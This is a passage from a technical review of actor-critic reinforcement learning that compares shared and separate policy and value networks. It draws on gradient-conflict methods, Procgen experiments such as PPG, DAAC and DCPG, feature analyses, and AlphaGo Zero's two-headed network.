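Here $\bar G$ is the average length, and $r_i$ is task $i$'s current loss as a fraction of its initial loss, divided by the average of that fraction over all tasks. A small gradient step on each $w_i$ brings $G_i$ closer to its target, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to the number of tasks. When $\alpha$ is above 0, tasks that are learning slowly get larger gradients. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives all tasks gradients of equal length, which in the example requires weights of about 1.38 and 0.62.

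**Uncertainty weighting**, from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018), learns one number $\sigma_i$ per task along with the network, by minimising

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2}+\log\sigma_i\right)$$

A large $\sigma_i$ reduces the weight on a task, and the logarithm stops $\sigma_i$ from growing without limit. For a fixed positive loss $L_i$, the best choice is $\sigma_i^2=L_i$, which gives the loss a weight of $1/(2L_i)$. A loss of 100 gets a weight of 0.005, and a loss of 0.5 gets a weight of 1. This would largely cancel the effect of reward units on the value loss.

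Both weighting methods need changes to suit an actor. Both use the loss as a measure of how well a task is going, but the policy loss depends on advantages recalculated for every batch, and it can be negative. When the loss is negative, uncertainty weighting can lower its objective without limit by shrinking $\sigma_i$ towards zero.

The table compares one small step of size $\epsilon$ in the example.

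| Method | Weight on policy | Weight on value | Change in policy loss | Change in value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | $+1.00\epsilon$ | $-3.00\epsilon$ |
| Weighted sum, $c=0.45$ | 1 | 0.45 | $-0.10\epsilon$ | $-0.25\epsilon$ |
| GradNorm, $\alpha=0$ | 1.38 | 0.62 | $-0.15\epsilon$ | $-0.33\epsilon$ |
| PCGrad | 3 | 1.4 | $-0.20\epsilon$ | $-1.00\epsilon$ |

PCGrad appears here with weights because its result, $(0.2,\,1.4)$, equals $3g_p+1.4g_v$. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad is always equivalent to choosing new loss weights at every step. This raises the question of whether well-chosen fixed weights would work as well.

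### Measurements on actor-critic agents

The cosine of −0.89 is invented, and the published measurements on real agents are more encouraging. *CASA* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tracked the cosine between the gradients for the policy and for the action values $Q(s,a)$ while agents with a shared trunk learned Atari games. The cosine was positive on average throughout training for both PPO and R2D2, an agent that learns action values and picks actions from them.

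This result makes sense for action values. When an action turns out better than expected, the policy loss raises its probability and the value loss raises its predicted return, and both can use much the same features. The usual PPO critic predicts only $V(s)$, which does not distinguish between actions, so the result may not apply to it.

Xiao and colleagues then designed an agent in which the two gradients are parallel in every state. Its policy is a softmax of the predicted advantages, so actions with higher predicted advantages get higher probabilities. On the games Breakout and Qbert, the arrangement with a separate action-value head performed worst of the six they compared. But the evaluator in their parallel design can never rank another action above the one the policy prefers, which would be a serious defect in a head meant to catch the policy's mistakes.

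Huh (2021), in *Mix and Mask Actor-Critic Methods*, compared features instead of gradients, using 100 networks trained to balance a pole on a cart. When the policy and critic had separate networks, their features became more alike during training, especially in the middle layers. With a shared trunk, their features grew apart after the shared layers. This is consistent with the two tasks needing similar general features but different final ones, though balancing a pole is a simple task, with only four numbers to track.

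### Re-tests against a weighted sum

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. They reported that a single agent trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of those in a set of 50. Without PCGrad, the same agent learned fewer than half the tasks in each set. Separate agents for each task eventually matched PCGrad's success rates, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

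Kurin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline. They trained on the unweighted sum of the losses and added standard techniques from single-task learning. On Meta-World these were better reward normalisation, a larger store of past experience and a penalty on large actor weights. They also tested three image datasets. None of the specialised methods they compared, PCGrad and four others, consistently beat the unweighted sum. On the 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A run took about 15 hours with the unweighted sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

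They argue that this is because the specialised methods mostly reduce overfitting. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, they removed the other protections against overfitting. The plain sum and most of the specialised methods then quickly brought the training loss on every task close to its minimum, which would be surprising if conflict were preventing the network from learning. The specialised methods began to overfit later than the plain sum, but stopping the plain-sum training early gave comparable accuracy.

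Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They trained translation models from English into French and one other language, choosing small models to make the languages compete. For each pair of languages they trained 54 models on a weighted sum of the two losses, using nine weightings and six learning rates. The best of these formed a curve of possible compromises between the two languages. PCGrad, GradNorm and the other methods they tested gave results on or behind that curve. In most of the runs where they tracked the task weights, the weights hardly changed during training, so these methods behaved much like a fixed weighting.

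On CelebA, the average test error was 9.23% for the weighted sum and 9.35% for PCGrad. That gap is far smaller than the range of errors earlier papers had reported for the weighted sum alone, from 8.71% to 9.99%. Xin and colleagues suspect that poor tuning of the baselines explains many of the published gains. In the translation experiments, trying only three widely spaced learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed.

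The two studies disagree about how much the loss weights matter. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were sufficient, even on street scenes where one loss was about ten times the other. On the same dataset, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best compromises gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. The second result is safer to rely on for an actor and a critic, because changing the units of reward changes the balance between their losses.

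Neither study tested an actor and a critic that share a trunk. In Kurin and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, the actor and the critic were separate networks, each shared across the robot tasks, so any conflicting gradients came from different tasks. The re-tests are still a good reason to tune $c$ before trying anything more complicated.

### What a negative cosine shows

A negative cosine means that a small step on one loss alone would raise the other, at that moment and on that batch. Yu and colleagues say that such conflict is not harmful on its own, but does damage when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients predict.

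A very negative cosine can even be a sign that training has finished. When the trunk settles at a compromise between the policy and value losses, the combined gradient is zero:

$$g_p+c\,g_v=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_p=-c\,g_v$$

Once training on the combined loss has converged, the two tasks' gradients on the shared weights cancel, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. A network midway through training could have a cosine of 0 and perform far worse on both tasks. The cosine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the losses are still falling.

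Conflict on the training data also does not always appear in the final results. Xin and colleagues trained a model on French and Romanian, with far less data for Romanian, and found that lower training loss on one language meant higher training loss on the other. On new sentences, however, a single weighting of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages. How much the model overfitted the Romanian data mattered more than the conflict.

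The cosine between two gradients is also the same in either order, but tasks need not help each other equally. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2020), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on different combinations of five vision tasks. Training a network to predict surface orientation as well tended to help the other tasks, but the surface predictions themselves often became less accurate. Which tasks helped each other also changed with the size of the network and the amount of data. An evaluator could likewise benefit from sharing a trunk with the policy while making that trunk slightly worse for the policy. Detecting this would require training the network with and without the second task.

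The absence of gradient conflict is equally weak evidence that an evaluator head can use the information in the shared network. A stop-gradient keeps the value loss from interfering with the shared network, but the head may still be unable to extract the information it needs.

### Conflict in large language models

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, measured gradients while training two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on mathematics and general chat. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients was often negative, and it varied across the network. They therefore applied PCGrad separately to each module, such as the attention block of one layer. Standard PCGrad computes a single dot product over the whole network, so strong conflict in one module can alter the update to modules that have none.

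Their average scores over all benchmarks were:

| Model | Training tasks | Plain mixing | PCGrad on the whole network | PCGrad per module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Also instruction following | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

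The gains on Llama are large. On Qwen, adding the third task shrinks the per-module version's advantage from 4.5 points to 0.4, and the whole-network version does worse than plain mixing. Most of the two-task gain on Qwen came from chat, where the average score rose from 38.0 to 50.6, while the mathematics score rose only from 58.9 to 60.0.

Computing time is less of an objection than it was in 2022, since the projections took only about 163 seconds of a 30-hour training run. But Cai and colleagues tested plain mixing with only a few ratios of mathematics to chat, and they took most of their training settings from earlier work. A carefully tuned mixture might still close the gap, as it did in Xin and colleagues' experiments.

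These experiments also had no critic. The training method instead estimates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The closest parallel in evaluator design is a single language model that learns both to solve problems and to judge solutions. Solving and judging, like mathematics and chat, are two kinds of text task that change the same weights, so their gradients could conflict in the same way.

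### How a new head can damage trained features

Adding an evaluator to a trained policy causes temporary interference. The new head starts with arbitrary weights, so its early errors are large whether or not the trunk's features are good. If gradients from the value loss reach the trunk, the optimizer will change the features to suit a head that has not yet learned to use them.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A small version of their argument uses a trunk with one feature, $z=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and a head that predicts $V=wz$. The correct value is $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, $b_1=b_2=1$, so the head only needs to learn $w=1$. But in every new training example, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, so the correct value is 1.

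If the trunk is frozen, the head learns $w=1$ and is also correct on an unfamiliar input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. If both parts instead learn at the same rate and the head starts at $w=2$, the initial prediction of 2 is too high, so the optimizer lowers $w$ and $b_1$ together. It never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ is always zero in training. With very small steps, $b_1^2-w^2$ stays at its initial value of −3, and training ends when $wb_1=1$, which gives $w\approx1.82$ and $b_1\approx0.55$. The prediction is then correct on the training examples, but it is 1.82 instead of 1 on the unfamiliar input, because the head has adapted to a feature that changed only for familiar inputs.

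The same thing happened in large image networks. Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which trains the trunk and a new head together, with training only the head. They used ten datasets with test images of an unfamiliar kind, such as satellite photographs from other continents. Full fine-tuning was on average about 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar kinds of image and about 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Training the head alone first and then fine-tuning everything was about 1 point better than full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on unfamiliar ones. In the small example, this remedy brings the head to $w=1$ while the trunk is still fixed. The error is then zero, so fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged.

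These experiments had no policy head, so they do not show how much a new evaluator would harm a policy that uses the same features. In the small example it would do some harm, because $z$ falls from 1 to 0.55 for familiar inputs, and a policy head trained on the old feature would receive the wrong number. Continued training on the policy loss would counteract this, but only in states that the policy still visits.

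A critic can't be trained in advance as completely as an image classifier, because its target changes when the policy improves. Even a perfect critic, such as the one that predicted 0.7 for a policy with a 70% success rate, has an error on almost every rollout. These errors average to zero, so a head trained in advance no longer pushes the features steadily in one direction, but each batch still adds noise to the trunk's updates. A stop-gradient removes both the steady push and the noise. Some developers of robot models use one for a new head that produces movements.

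## Experiments with shared and separate networks in video-game agents

Gradient measurements can show that two losses pull a trunk in different directions, but not whether this makes the agent better or worse. To test that, researchers train the same kind of agent with a shared trunk and with separate networks, and compare the results. Much of this work uses video games, and nearly all of it reports the policy's score. A shared trunk can raise that score because the critic's loss trains features that help the policy, even if the critic gains nothing from the policy. An evaluator head depends on features trained for the policy also helping the evaluator, and only a few of the measurements address that directly.

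### The games and the baseline agent

Procgen is a set of 16 video games in which a program generates each level from a random seed. The levels of a game share their rules but differ in layout, background and the position of enemies. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of 15 actions. In the usual "easy" setting, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and researchers then test it on unseen levels. Score scales differ between games, so most papers divide an agent's score in each game by PPO's score in that game and average the results. A PPO-normalised score of 150 means the agent scored 1.5 times as much as PPO on average.

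PPO's limit on policy updates uses a ratio $\rho$, the current probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent took it. For each batch of rollouts, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)$$

where "clip" limits $\rho$ to the given range and $\epsilon$ is 0.2 in these experiments. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out better than expected. Training raises its probability, but the objective stops rewarding further increases at 0.6. This limit allows PPO to train on the same batch several times. One pass through the batch is an *epoch*. With an ordinary shared trunk, the policy and the critic train for the same number of epochs, because each update uses both losses. Separate networks remove that restriction.

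### Phasic Policy Gradient

Cobbe and colleagues designed Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) to keep the shared features and avoid the interference. PPG uses one network for the policy and another for the critic, and attaches a second value head to the policy network. Training alternates between two phases.

1. In the *policy phase*, the agent collects a batch of rollouts. The policy network trains on it for one epoch with PPO's policy loss, and the critic network trains for one epoch with the value loss. The agent stores the states and their value targets, then repeats the process until it has done this 32 times.
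2. In the *auxiliary phase*, both networks train for six epochs on all 32 stored batches. The extra value head learns to predict the stored targets, and this time its gradient reaches the policy's trunk. The critic network continues to train on the value loss.

The policy network's loss in the auxiliary phase is

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(V_{\text{aux}}(s)-\hat R)^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

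The KL divergence is zero when the old and new policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they differ. With $\beta=1$, the trunk can learn features that help predict value as long as the policy head's output probabilities barely change. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as distilling value features into the policy network. This is the extra head's only purpose, since the advantages come from the separate critic.

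Each batch contains 65,536 steps, so an auxiliary phase runs about once every 2.1 million steps, or 48 times in a run of 100 million. The policy loss uses each step once, while the critic trains on it seven times.

PPG needed less data than a carefully tuned PPO agent in nearly every game. PPO did best with three epochs per batch, but PPG's policy gained little from more than one. Cobbe and colleagues infer that PPO's extra epochs help because its critic benefits from them. Running the auxiliary phase too often made PPG worse, probably because each run disturbs the policy a little despite the penalty. PPG did only slightly worse when the critic network trained more in the policy phase and not at all in the auxiliary phase, so the timing of the critic's extra training matters little.

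The single-network version is the closest to an evaluator head. During the policy phase only, a stop-gradient keeps the critic's training from changing the shared trunk, so that training adjusts only the critic's head. Cobbe and colleagues had worried that the critic would train badly under this restriction, but they saw no major problem. This version has about half the weights of the two-network version and did almost as well.

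This result suggests that a small value head can stay useful through the roughly two million steps of policy training between auxiliary phases, which is encouraging for designs that update the trunk for the evaluator only occasionally. It does not show that a value head can work with features trained only by the policy loss, because after the first auxiliary phase the value loss has already shaped the trunk.

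### Levels that need the same action but have different values

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sharing can do harm even if the two losses never interfere. They compare two levels of the game Ninja, in which the goal always lies to the agent's right. The opening screens have the same layout and differ only in their colours and background patterns, and the best action in both is to move right. But a trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the two opening screens have different values:

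$$10\times0.999^{24}\approx 9.76,\qquad 10\times0.999^{50}\approx 9.51$$

The opening screen does not show how long the level is. A critic can predict both values correctly only by recognising the level, perhaps from its background, and this knowledge is useless in a new level. If the critic shares its trunk with the policy, the policy may come to rely on backgrounds as well. Raileanu and Fergus call this the *policy-value representation asymmetry*. The values in this example differ by only 0.25 points, but levels can also differ in how often the agent fails, which would make the gap much larger.

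Their remedy is an agent called DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), which has a separate critic and a policy network with an extra head that predicts the advantage of an action. Raileanu and Fergus added the head because they expected the policy loss alone to be too noisy to train good features from images. They chose the advantage because it depends much less on the length of the level. In Ninja, waiting for one step delays the goal by one step, which loses the agent about 0.0098 points in the short level and about 0.0095 in the long one.

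A second version, IDAAC, also trains a small network to tell which of two screens came earlier in an episode, using only the policy trunk's features. The trunk is trained to make this impossible, so its features are less likely to encode how much of the level remains.

Raileanu and Fergus tested two partial versions of DAAC. One kept the separate critic but gave the policy network a value head instead of the advantage head. The other put the policy, value and advantage heads on a single trunk. DAAC did better than both in most games, on training levels and on new ones. The first comparison is more informative because both agents had a separate critic with the same amount of training, and differed only in whether the policy's trunk was also trained to predict value or advantage.

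The table gives PPO-normalised scores from the original paper and from a rerun in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022).

| Agent | Original, training levels | Original, new levels | Rerun, training levels | Rerun, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 136.7 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 104.4 | 136.7 |
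| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 99.7 | 129.9 |

In the original results, PPG did better on training levels and DAAC did better on new ones. The asymmetry argument predicts this, because PPG trains its policy's trunk to predict value. But in the rerun, PPG did better on both. Raileanu and Fergus list the same training settings for all 16 games, but Moon and colleagues report that they could reproduce the original scores only by changing some settings from game to game. For the rerun, they kept the settings the same across games.

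In the original paper's per-game scores, BigFish and Plunder account for about 60% of DAAC's average gain over PPO on new levels. On Plunder, DAAC scored 20.7 in that paper but 5.6 in the rerun. The asymmetry argument may still be right, but DAAC's average score is weak evidence for it.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents with shared networks on 200 to 10,000 levels. In most games, agents that trained on more levels scored higher on new ones but had larger value errors at the end of training. Raileanu and Fergus take this as a sign that a shared network must trade accurate values for a general policy. But more levels make values harder to memorise and give the policy more varied practice, so the score and the error could rise together even if neither affected the other.

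### A shared trunk that did better than separate networks

Moon and colleagues also built an agent called DCPG (delayed-critic policy gradient), which returns to a single trunk. They started from the observation that critics tend to memorise when they train on many levels. As the number of levels grew, the gradients of the value loss agreed less across states, which suggests that the critic was learning states one by one instead of finding a general rule.

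DCPG has the same two phases as PPG. In the policy phase, the policy trains as usual, while a penalty keeps the value head's outputs close to what they were before the phase began. The value loss applies only in the auxiliary phase, which has 32 batches to learn from, and a KL penalty then keeps the policy close to its old outputs. The two penalties limit how much training one head changes the other's outputs. A stop-gradient protects the trunk from the value loss but doesn't stop policy training from degrading the value head's readout.

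On new levels, DCPG scored 184.5 and PPG scored 160.3. When Moon and colleagues added a separate critic, trained as in PPG, to supply the advantages, the score fell to 174.4. Training the shared trunk to recognise which screens and actions follow one another raised the score to 202.2. A trunk that learns to predict value can therefore support a policy that performs well on new levels. The amount and variety of the data used in each value update seem to matter more than whether the two heads share a trunk.

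### What the actor's and critic's features contain

Garcin and colleagues examined the features themselves. They call a trunk $\phi^*$ an *optimal representation* for a head if it meets two conditions. With the best possible head, it must reach the lowest loss that any trunk and head could reach:

$$\min_{\omega}\ell(\omega,\phi^*)=\min_{\omega,\phi}\ell(\omega,\phi)$$

An optimal representation contains everything the head needs and as little else as possible, so the trunk that produces it must have the fewest distinct outputs of any trunk that gives the head what it needs.

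They illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, which it accepts or rejects. Correct decisions earn more than mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake earns nothing, there is no discounting and the line holds up to ten parts. The best policy makes every decision correctly, so the value is the number of parts left.

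The actor's optimal representation has two outputs, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic's has ten, one for each possible number of parts left. Neither representation is useful to the other head. A policy that received only the number of parts left could not tell good parts from defective ones. According to Garcin and colleagues, it would do best to reject every part to avoid ending the episode early.

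From this they argue that a shared trunk generally can't be optimal for both heads. This conclusion depends on the second condition. A trunk with 20 outputs could record both the right decision and the number of parts left, which would let each head do as well as possible. It would fall short of optimal only because it isn't the smallest trunk for either head. As in the one-feature example in the section on theory, the conflict disappears when the trunk has room for both facts.

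Garcin and colleagues have a reason to care about size, which is that unnecessary features can help the policy to memorise levels. They bound how much the policy's average return can drop between training levels and the full range of levels:

$$\text{drop}\ \le\ D\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(Z_A;L)}{|L|}}$$

$D$ is the width of the range of possible returns, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $I(Z_A;L)$ measures how much the actor's features reveal about which level the agent is playing. If the agent plays all levels equally often and the features identify them perfectly, $I(Z_A;L)$ equals $\ln|L|$. The bound is then 23% of $D$ for 200 levels, but only 4% for 10,000. So level-specific features are less of a danger when the training data is more varied, and results from agents trained on 200 levels may overstate the harm of sharing a network in other settings.

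Garcin and colleagues trained PPO on Procgen with shared and separate networks. At the end of training, they estimated four kinds of mutual information from samples of 4,096 steps on the training levels. In the table, $Z$ is the features at one step and $Z'$ is the features at the next. The percentages compare each separate network with the shared trunk.

| Measure | What a high value means | Actor | Critic |
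|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | The features reveal which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | The features reveal the return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Two successive sets of features reveal the action taken between them | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | The features at one step help to identify those at the next | −96% | +324% |

The separate actor learned less about which level it was playing and more about the effects of its actions. The critic did the opposite, and its features changed much more predictably from step to step. The assembly line has the same pattern. If nine parts are left, eight will be left next, but the right decision about one part doesn't help predict anything about the following part. The networks specialised in much the same way in PPG and DCPG.

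PPO agents with separate networks also scored higher than those with a shared network, and extra weights do not explain the difference. Garcin and colleagues tested agents with 0.6 million to 4.8 million weights, and a separated agent outperformed a shared one with four times as many weights.

PPG and DCPG deliberately put value information into the policy's trunk, yet both outperform plain PPO. Garcin and colleagues varied the size of PPG's auxiliary batches and found that value training improved the policy only if the batches were large and diverse. They suggest that the trunk learns the aspects of value that hold across levels from such batches, but is more likely to memorise when the batches are small. This explanation also fits DCPG's high scores.

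### How a critic changes the data the actor collects

Surprisingly, the table shows that the separate actor's features contained 37% more information about value than the shared trunk's, even though they were not trained with a value loss. The actor's trunk might have become better at extracting this information, or the agent might have visited states whose screens contained more of it.

To distinguish these possibilities, Garcin and colleagues estimated what share of the value information in the screens was still present in the actor's features. The share was 89.3% with a shared trunk and 90.1% with separate networks, which is not a significant difference. The screens the agent saw had changed, however, because a separate critic still supplies the advantages that train the policy and so influences where the agent goes. It had steered the agent towards states where the return was easier to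 predict.

A training objective called MICo, which makes the distance between two states' features reflect the difference in their values, could strengthen this effect. When applied to the critic alone, MICo usually increased how much information the screens carried about value and lowered the policy's score. When combined with an advantage head on the actor, it reduced that information and raised the score sharply. The researchers did not expect this interaction.

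An evaluator's error on its own policy's rollouts can fall because the policy now visits states that are easier to judge, even if the evaluator's accuracy on any fixed set of states hasn't changed. Testing every version of the evaluator on the same states would avoid this problem.

### Why two comparisons disagree

Cobbe and colleagues also compared plain PPO with shared and separate networks, and the separate version did much worse. Raileanu and Fergus say its learning curves show no progress on many of the games. Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks did better, on both training levels and new ones. They cite Cobbe and colleagues as finding that full separation helps, but that result was for PPG, in which the policy's trunk still learns from value targets.

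The two experiments used the same learning rate, discount factor, rollout length and clipping range. They differed, or may have differed, in several other ways:

| Setting | Experiment in which sharing won | Experiment in which separation won |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100 million | 25 million |
| Difficulty | Not stated | Easy, 200 levels |
| Games played in parallel | 256 | 64 |
| Epochs with a shared network | 3 | 3 |
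| Epochs with separate networks | Not stated | 1 for the actor, 9 for the critic |
| Optimizer for separate networks | Adam, arrangement not stated | Adam, one for each network |

The number of epochs is the most likely cause. A separate critic has to learn all its features from the value loss, so three passes through each batch may leave it undertrained, and its poor advantage estimates would then slow the policy's learning. Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with PPG showed that the critic can use many more passes than the policy. After a search, Raileanu and Fergus also settled on one epoch for the actor and nine for the critic in DAAC.

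The optimizers could matter too, because clipping the combined gradient of both networks would let a large critic gradient shrink the actor's updates. The longer training or a different difficulty setting might also have favoured sharing. The published settings aren't enough to identify the cause. Repeating the comparison with only the epoch counts changed would be an easy way to test the most likely one.

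The disagreement also affects the case for DAAC. Raileanu and Fergus added its advantage head because they took Cobbe and colleagues' result as evidence that a policy network can't learn good features from the policy loss alone. But in Garcin and colleagues' experiments, a separate actor with no extra head did well, and adding an advantage head on its own made no noticeable difference. A policy loss can evidently train a good trunk from images, at least in the easy setting and with enough training for the critic.

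Cobbe and colleagues suspect that sharing a network matters most when agents learn from images, and note that it is often unnecessary when the input is a short list of numbers. Among the earlier work that considered separating the networks to learn from less data, Raileanu and Fergus cite a large 2020 comparison of reinforcement-learning methods by Andrychowicz and colleagues.

### How well the critics judged

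The most relevant number for evaluator heads in Garcin and colleagues' analysis is the 90.1% retained by a trunk trained only on the policy loss. The separate critic's trunk, trained only to predict value, retained 93.7%. By this measure, learning to act left nearly as much information about value in the features as learning to predict value did.

These measurements have three limitations. Mutual information does not show whether a small head could extract the information. The measurements come from training levels, where recognising the level is a good way to predict the return. And the estimator sometimes undercounts the information in the screens, which would make both percentages too high. A stronger test would freeze the policy's trunk, fit a value head to it and compare the head's predictions with actual returns on new levels.

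Memorising levels can make a critic look better than it is. Raileanu and Fergus tracked the predictions of several critics through a level of Ninja, where the true value rises steadily as the agent approaches the goal. The critic of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted an almost straight rise. An agent trained on 10,000 levels had a better policy on new levels, but its critic did not predict such a straight rise. The first critic was more accurate here because it had apparently learned how long this level was, which would not help it in a level it had never seen.

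A critic can also help the policy when its predictions are inaccurate. Early in training, DCPG's value head predicted returns that were too low because it lagged behind the improving policy, but in most games it caught up later. Moon and colleagues also lowered the predictions of PPG's critic directly, using either a lower discount factor or a penalty on large values. Each method raised PPG's normalised score by about 10 points on both training and new levels, even though the predictions were still biased at the end of training. If a less accurate critic can produce a better policy, the policy's score is a poor measure of an evaluator's accuracy.

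Other recent work improves the policy by giving the critic more information. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a critic cannot tell levels apart. Suppose that an easy and a hard level look identical and occur equally often. The better of two actions earns 1 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 and 0. As the policy learns to choose the better action, the critic's prediction approaches the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6. The worse action in the easy level then has an estimated advantage of +0.3, so training encourages it, and the better action in the hard level has −0.4, so training discourages it. These errors cancel in the average update for any fixed policy, but the agent learns from individual samples, so the errors can still send it on a longer path to the best policy.

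Their solution is to give the critic, but not the actor, the identity of the current level. They tried two versions on Procgen. One adjusted the critic's features for each level, which raised the average normalised score on new levels by 21.2%. The other gave each level its own value head, which raised the score by 40.8%. The size of these gains may not carry over to stronger agents, because the baseline was weak. It scored 8.0 on new levels of StarPilot, where Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agent scored 24.9.

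These results support the idea that a critic needs some facts about a level that the policy doesn't need. In a separate experiment with a simulated walking robot, giving the same index to both the actor and the critic made performance collapse on familiar and new terrain. But the index exists only for training levels, and Liu and colleagues discard the critic after training. An evaluator head would have to judge unfamiliar situations without that information.

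## Evidence from board-game programs with a policy head and a value head

Programs that play Go and chess use their evaluator before every move. Their games end in a clear result, so researchers can check the evaluator's predictions against known outcomes. A video-game agent uses its critic only during training, to improve the policy, so few experiments measure the critic's accuracy.

### How one search trains both heads

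DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its network, which has one trunk and two heads. Given a position $s$, the policy head outputs a probability for each move, and the value head outputs a number $v$ from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero.

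Going by the published layer sizes, the value head has about 93,000 weights, compared with about 22 million in the trunk. The head reduces the 256 features at each of the board's 361 points to one number, then passes those 361 numbers through a hidden layer to get $v$.

Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

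$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the policy head's probability for move $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position and the search updates the averages along the path.

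The search supplies the policy head's target directly, and the value head's target through the games it plays. If $\pi_a$ is the share of visits that went to move $a$, and $z$ is the final result of the game, the loss is

$$L = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Both terms train the trunk, with equal weight and no stop-gradient.

Suppose the policy head gives 95% to a quiet move and 5% to a winning sacrifice, and $c$ is 1. The value head rates every position after the quiet move at 0 and every position after the sacrifice at 0.8. The search starts with the quiet move, but that move's bonus shrinks with each visit, and after 19 visits the search tries the sacrifice. By the end of 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training, about 97% of the visits have gone to the sacrifice. Training then raises the probability that the policy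 head gives the sacrifice. If the value head had wrongly rated the positions after the sacrifice at −0.8, the search would have abandoned it. Search can therefore correct the policy head's mistakes only if the value head judges the resulting positions well, or if the search runs deep enough to reach positions that the value head judges well.

Search makes the program much stronger than the policy head alone. The final AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the policy head's most probable move, and 5,185 when it used search. A 200-point lead on this scale means a 75% chance of winning.

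### AlphaGo Zero with combined and separate networks

Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games. Two had a shared trunk, and two had separate policy and value networks. In each pair, one used an older type of layer and the other a newer type. The researchers tested the predictions on positions from professional human games and also had each version play using AlphaGo Zero's search, with 5 seconds per move.

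Sharing made the network slightly less accurate at predicting the professionals' moves and more accurate at predicting who won. It also raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, or about a 97% win rate against the separate version. Part of this gain came from speed, since separate networks need two trunk passes per position and so can search fewer positions in 5 seconds. But speed can't explain why the shared network predicted winners better, because that test involved no search. Silver and colleagues think the more important cause is that training on both tasks leads the network to learn features that are useful for both.

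The drop in the value head's error on a fixed set of positions is better evidence about evaluators than a policy's score, because it measures the evaluator directly. But the value loss helped train the shared trunk, so the result does not show what a value head could do with features trained only to choose moves.

In another experiment, closer to that question, they trained a combined network on games between human amateurs and multiplied the value loss by 0.01 so that the trunk learned mostly from predicting moves. The network's squared error on game results was 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on new ones. An earlier value network, trained on the same source of games, had errors of 0.19 and 0.37, so it had largely memorised the results. Every position in a game has the same result, so 200 positions from one game provide 200 moves to learn from but only one result. The combined network's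 value head seems to have used features learned from the moves instead of memorising games, as in Caruana's account of eavesdropping. The newer network was also deeper and used a different type of layer, so sharing may not explain all of the improvement.

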